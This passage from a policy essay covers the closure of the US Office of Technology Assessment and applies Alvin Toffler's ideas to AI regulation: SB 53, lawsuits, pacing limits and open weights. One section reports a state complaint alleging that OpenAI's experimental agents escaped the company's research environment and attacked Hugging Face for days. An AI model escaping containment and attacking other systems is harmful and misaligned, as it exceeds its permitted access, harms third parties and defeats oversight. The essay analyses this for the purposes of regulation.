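The office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other publications. Its annual budget rose from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, and for its last decade Congress capped its permanent staff at 143.

The most common complaint about the office was that it was too slow. A full study could take eighteen months or more, partly because outside experts reviewed it. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said the reports often came well after Congress had decided. The office tried to help sooner with briefings, testimony and short papers, but in its early years critics had accused it of producing too many short analyses. Eighteen months is reasonable for a question that will stay open for five years, as the polygraph question did, but too long for a study meant to inform a vote next month.

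The charge of bias was more damaging. In 1980 the journalist Donald Lambro accused the office of serving Kennedy's political interests. The worst dispute began in 1984, over a paper casting doubt on President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, the planned missile shield known as "Star Wars". The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised the office's quality controls but accused one of its divisions of caring more about discrediting the shield than about balanced analysis. The administration also accused the office of exposing defence secrets, though Kunkle reports that this charge did not hold up. Rush Holt, a physicist who later served in Congress, maintained that the office had simply seen that the technology would not work as claimed.

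The selection of topics is a better reason to suspect bias than an unfavourable finding, which is not in itself evidence of bias. Committee chairmen requested many of the studies, and Democrats controlled the House from the office's founding until 1995. Even if each study was fair, the studies as a group could have had a partisan slant if one party had picked most of the questions. Equal party representation on the board was a safeguard, but the board could not make a chairman request a study whose answer he didn't want.

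The third charge was that other agencies could do the same work. In Kunkle's history, this overlap looks like a result of the office's efforts to survive. Its second director, Russell Peterson, drew up his own list of priorities and lasted barely a year. John Gibbons, who took over in 1979, concentrated on answering committees' requests, and after the missile dispute the office mostly avoided contentious subjects. That won it a good reputation in Congress but also made it look more like the Congressional Research Service, which already answered members' questions. If the office had acted as the independent early-warning system Daddario had imagined, it might have been harder to replace, but Congress would probably have closed it sooner.

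### Closure under Toffler's friend

Republicans won control of Congress in the 1994 elections and promised to shrink the government. Ron Packard, who managed the bill that funded Congress, told the House that the office had "done a good job" but that other agencies could take over whatever was essential. The House voted to move the office's functions to the Congressional Research Service. The Senate's appropriations committee objected that the move would damage that service, and it never happened. Congress ended the office's funding in 1995, leaving only enough money to close it.

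Newt Gingrich, a friend and admirer of the Tofflers, was Speaker when the House abolished the federal body that most resembled one of Alvin Toffler's proposals. Fresh Air's interview page, *Heidi Toffler*, says he had sought the couple out some twenty years earlier and urged every member of Congress to read their latest book. The Los Angeles Times reported in *What Gingrich Skipped in His Guru's Bible* (1995) that he had told a committee to judge each proposal by whether it would help America become a "Third Wave information society".

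Gingrich took his language from *The Third Wave*, but that doesn't mean Toffler's ideas led to the closure, since Toffler had still asked in that book for stiffer tests of new technology. *The New Republic* warned readers against identifying the Tofflers' philosophy with that of conservative Republicans. *A Curious Letter from Newt Gingrich on OTA* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2019) published a letter from 2006 in which Gingrich later called the office a "very important institution" and said he was interested in new ways to re-establish it. He was writing to Amo Houghton, a Republican who had tried to save the office, so politeness may partly explain his praise.

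### What replaced it

Congress stopped funding the office but never repealed the 1972 Act, so it could revive the office by funding it again and appointing a new board. The House tried to do this in 2019, approving $6 million for the 2020 financial year, but the final law included no money for the office.

By then Congress had turned to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending. In 2001 it gave the GAO up to $500,000 for a trial assessment of fingerprint, face and other biometric technologies for border control. The GAO had published sixteen assessments by April 2020, far fewer than the old office had. In 2019, at Congress's direction, it set up a team for Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics, with 49 staff and plans for as many as 140. The National Academy of Public Administration reviewed the arrangements that year and recommended strengthening the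 GAO's team, but did not evaluate reviving the old office. Michael McCord, a member of its panel, noted that Congress had chosen not to revive the office for 25 years.

The GAO team is part of a larger agency, which makes it harder for Congress to abolish separately, but it still depends on Congress for money. In 2025 the House Appropriations Committee proposed cutting the GAO's budget by nearly half, though the spending law that Congress passed that November kept it level. Like the office it replaced, the team can advise Congress about a new technology but cannot delay the technology's release.

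## The same measures in the dispute over regulating AI

Chapter 19 of *Future Shock* includes an example of AI, a proposed computer assistant called OLIVER (On-Line Interactive Vicarious Expediter and Responder). Such an assistant was speculation in 1970, but people can now buy one. History of Information's *Licklider & Taylor Describe Features of the Future ARPANET* traces OLIVER to a 1968 paper by J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist at MIT, and Robert Taylor, who directed the computing office at the Pentagon's research agency.

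Toffler wrote that the simplest OLIVER would pay the rent, order razor blades and remind its owner of his wife's birthday. A more advanced version would analyse his words and choices, work out his values and "handle larger and larger decisions for him". Groups of OLIVERs could meet without their owners. Toffler quoted an enthusiast who said that OLIVER would know if its owner was cheating on his wife, and would help.

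Toffler asked, but did not answer, whether people wanted "a world peopled with OLIVERs", when and on what terms they wanted it, and who should have access to OLIVERs. By 2026 companies were selling personal agents that could browse the web, send email and make purchases for their users. These companies and their customers had therefore decided whether and when to have such agents, without any public decision.

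### OLIVER and the four questions

The answers below apply Toffler's four questions to the agents now on sale. The answers are not his own, because he never asked those questions about OLIVER.

A reviewer would find almost no physical side effects on the user's phone, because the agent does its work in data centres that may be hundreds of miles away. The electricity those data centres need depends on how many people use agents and how much work they give them, so a test in one household would reveal very little about it.

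The cheating husband's case shows one social effect, since OLIVER would serve its owner well by harming someone who never agreed to use it. Other social effects depend on how many people have an agent. A tenant whose agent haggles over the rent may save money while few others have one. Once every landlord has one too, that advantage disappears, and tenants without an agent are worse off. This is a reason to take Toffler's point about access seriously.

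The question about values is hardest to answer for this kind of product, because an agent that infers its owner's values from his choices also influences those choices by selecting the options he sees. If it suggests the same three restaurants every Friday, he may choose them because they were suggested, and the agent may then infer that he prefers them. A reviewer could ask users what they want before they get an agent and again a year later, but would still have to decide which answer to trust.

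Toffler hoped OLIVER would spare people from having to make too many decisions, and it might do that for its owner. But an agent can send offers, bookings and complaints with almost no effort, so everybody else would have more to deal with. The models behind the agents also speed up AI research. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes AI systems as increasingly involved in building their own successors. By Toffler's fourth question, OLIVER could therefore calm its owner's life while adding to the acceleration around him.

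These answers support conditions but not a ban. For example, a rule could require an agent to ask permission before spending more than a set sum, or to tell other people whom it is acting for.

### Reports, complaints and liability

Several measures that governments have adopted or campaigners have proposed for AI resemble Toffler's. Drug approval and pollution law are more obvious models for these measures, so the resemblance is not evidence that he inspired them.

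California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, comes close to the public report Toffler wanted before a technology's release. It requires a developer to publish a report on a new "frontier" model by the time it releases the model, and the largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The state does not approve or reject the model. The law also covers a much narrower range of harm than Toffler had in mind. A catastrophe means death or serious injury to more than fifty people, or more than $1 billion in damage, so developers don't have to report on a model's effects on family life or values.

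Under the law as enacted, a model is frontier only if its training took more than 10^26 calculations. If developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with less computing, a fixed threshold will miss the models legislators most wanted to cover.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants federal law to go further. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls for compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, and "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company with the same access as an employee. These evaluators would be more independent than the in-house analysts Toffler wanted if someone other than the company paid them and they could publish their findings. Anthropic has begun working with some evaluators, but it does so voluntarily and could stop.

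At least one present-day writer cites Toffler in support of a technology ombudsman. A column in the South African newspaper Daily Maverick retells the story of OLIVER, blames social media algorithms for spreading conspiracy theories, and suggests that it may be time to create such an office. One reader asked who would be fit to serve as "our arbiter of truth". Another wanted a broadly representative panel, independent of government. The first reader's objection to the column is reasonable, because an official who handled complaints about misinformation would have to judge what people may say. Toffler's own example, detergent in the water supply, doesn't raise this problem.

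A state attorney general already does part of the job for AI. Rob Bonta of California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a cyberattack that its experimental models carried out. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, an old legal claim against conduct that harms a whole community. The suit avoids one problem with Toffler's damage suits, because a court can impose a penalty without working out how much each victim lost.

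Bonta also used publicity, as Toffler's ombudsman would have. He told a press conference, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). Toffler thought it vital to make clear who was responsible, and Bonta did so. But Bonta also has to deal with every other kind of lawbreaking in California, and he sued four months after the attack.

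The current argument over paying for harm is more about liability than insurance. Amodei says AI companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every regulation, but he doesn't think liability is enough by itself. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes and supports both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He says liability alone is insufficient because the incentives "do not line up".

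A company has too little reason to be careful when it could cause more damage than it can pay for. Suppose a company worth $100 billion takes a one per cent risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion. If the damage happened, most of the victims would get nothing. Toffler's insurance pool could pay more of them, if insurers found a way to price the risk.

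### A court order or a speed limit

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, asking for something like Toffler's injunction. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. They argue that the companies have broken California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's computer systems. To show that they have been harmed themselves, the groups say the threat has forced them to divert resources from other work. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reported the next day that no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

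Unlike Toffler's appraisal agency, these plaintiffs are private groups. They want to stop development as well as release, so they reject his distinction between discovery and diffusion. A judge who agreed with them would have to define a "new model", supervise five companies and decide when the danger had passed, while every other developer kept working. Bonta's suit would be easier for a court to handle, because it concerns how one company tests its models.

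The companies themselves have proposed ways to slow down. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 technical staff to projects that included alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay. The delay is a real disadvantage for a company in a close race, but Anthropic chose its length and can end it at any time.

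A shared limit would need a measure of progress, which Toffler never had. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested pretraining loss. During pretraining a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. The loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. Perplexity expresses the same thing on a more intuitive scale. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

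In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), explains how the proposal would work. Companies would adopt common limits that combine loss with other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a given milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. This condition improves on Toffler's injunction, which didn't make clear when the delay would end.

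Loss reflects gains in efficiency that a limit on computing power would miss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a member of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, who points out that much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but says it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers teach a model to solve science problems or write code. A company could therefore make a model much more capable without changing its loss.

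Anthropic's safety policy also contains a version of Toffler's fourth question, a threshold that is met when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which capabilities improve. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that in November the company declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier it had said that its newest model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. Even with full access to its own records, Anthropic had to answer the question partly by forecasting.

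Pachocki and Amodei want pacing to give developers time to make their models safe, while Toffler wanted it in *Future Shock* to give ordinary people time to adapt. A company could reach every safety milestone and still change people's jobs faster than they could learn new ones.

### Should companies need permission?

Review before release makes most sense where an accident could cause very large, irreparable damage. Rao (2026), in *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future*, cites one of AI's "godfathers", who argued in the Financial Times that governments should treat AI like medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. Competition is another reason for mandatory review. A company that spends another six months on tests may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, but that risk is smaller if the law requires every company to run the tests.

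The comparison with medicine is only partly convincing. A drug company tests a drug for a stated use, while people use a general-purpose model for whatever they think of. A regulator could check whether a model can break into a computer network, but could not test everything millions of users might try. Even the narrower checks are becoming more difficult. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) write in their latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

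Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, makes the general case against review in *Permissionless Innovation*, first published in 2014. He thinks people should be free to try new technologies by default, unless someone can make a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. Society can deal with other problems as they arise, through the courts and ordinary consumer protection. He argues that governments that plan around the worst outcomes will prevent many of the best ones. These losses are easy to overlook, because a patient who dies waiting for a treatment rarely knows that a regulator delayed it.

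Thierer's exception for serious harm brings him closer to Toffler than the title of his book suggests. Toffler's agency would have had to persuade a judge before delaying anything, so under both schemes an innovation could go ahead unless somebody made the case against it. They differ more over what to do when nobody knows enough to make that case. Toffler would sometimes have made the company run a trial and publish the results before going ahead. Thierer's default of allowing innovation works well for a restaurant-booking agent, which makes small mistakes that people can learn from, but badly for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, because the first clear evidence of harm could be an epidemic.

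A newer objection is that controlling models should not be the main effort. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, consider AI transformative but expect human and organisational change to determine how fast it affects society. They also expect very capable models to remain widely available. If so, keeping one model off the market protects people only until they encounter another. They want societies to become more resilient and to reform their institutions, for example by finding faster ways to test drugs. They say self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, and complain that people who want to preserve the status quo resist even these.

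Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that slowing down "can buy valuable time". Resilience takes time to build, and the United States seems to be behind. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. A review that held back a dangerous model for six months would be useful if power companies and hospitals spent that time fixing their systems, but otherwise it would only postpone the trouble.

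Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states such as China to build advanced AI first. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply that American restraint would slow Chinese companies too, because they copy and steal from American ones. That seems right for a short delay, but a long one would give Chinese companies more time to make their own advances.

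Swenson reports that President Trump has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, which was also Toffler's first preference, and that federal lawmakers had not regulated the technology by the time Democrats won control of Congress in November. *Could regulations reduce the risk from Artificial Intelligence?*, a September 2026 round-up of opinion in The Week, quoted Trump dismissing insiders' warnings as a "HOAX", but also noted that the Republican governors of Florida and Utah were pursuing their own regulations.

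### Is release too late?

Toffler's plan left research alone and controlled inventions at the point where they spread. In July 2026 OpenAI's experimental models did damage without reaching that point. According to Bonta's complaint, agents running on these models got out of the company's research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hundreds of agents took part over roughly two and a half days. The complaint states that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them during experiments and training. It also states that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it.

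OpenAI acknowledges the attack, but the other claims are allegations. The company told the Wall Street Journal that it had improved safety since the summer. Public Citizen's JB Branch named Anthropic and Meta as well as OpenAI when he said that AI companies' systems had "breached security barriers and attacked other companies".

A reviewer who examined only the finished product would have missed the Hugging Face attack, and might have approved a version whose safeguards worked. Toffler could accept rules for testing without giving up his principle. A university can let a virologist study any virus and still require a sealed laboratory. A government could likewise require AI companies to isolate their tests from the internet and monitor them constantly, without telling researchers what to study.

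Acceleration is harder to fit into Toffler's scheme. When a company uses an unreleased model to design the next one, the model affects the pace of change before it reaches customers. Limiting the speed of that process would restrict research, which Toffler promised scientists he would leave free. Amodei proposes such a limit to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human control.

Control at release would still be useful for harms that depend on how many people have a model, such as widespread email fraud or the loss of millions of jobs, which a laboratory accident can't cause. But if a government could afford only one kind of inspection, the summer's events suggest that it should start inside the laboratory.

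### Weights that nobody can recall

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Some companies publish the weights so that people can download, study and modify the model without depending on the company. Once others have made copies, the company can't recall them, install a safety update or see what people do with them.

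Toffler wrote his rule about correctable effects for interventions in nature, such as the plan to flood Brazil, so it applies only loosely to software. The test is whether anyone can monitor the effects and possibly correct them. The effects of published model weights are hard to monitor because people can use the weights in private. Whether anyone can correct the effects depends on what the model can do. If criminals use it to exploit a flaw in a program, the program's makers can repair the flaw even though the model is still in circulation, but no comparable repair exists if the model helps someone release a new biological virus.

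The rule therefore allows open models that are weak or that add little to what people can already download. It would count against the first open model with a dangerous ability that defenders couldn't counter in time. Kapoor and colleagues expect capable models to stay widely available, which weakens the case for withholding later models but not the first one.

Theft of a model's weights would have the same result as publishing them. Amodei said one reason for delaying Anthropic's next model was to secure the company's weights better. Toffler's rule supports that reason, because a company that can't protect its weights can't promise to correct anything afterwards.

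Before publishing a model's weights, a developer could offer the model only through its own servers, where it can detect misuse and withdraw access. This would be a limited trial of the kind Toffler recommended. It would not reveal everything people might do once they had the weights and could remove the safeguards, so the developer would also have to pay testers to try that in a sealed environment before release.
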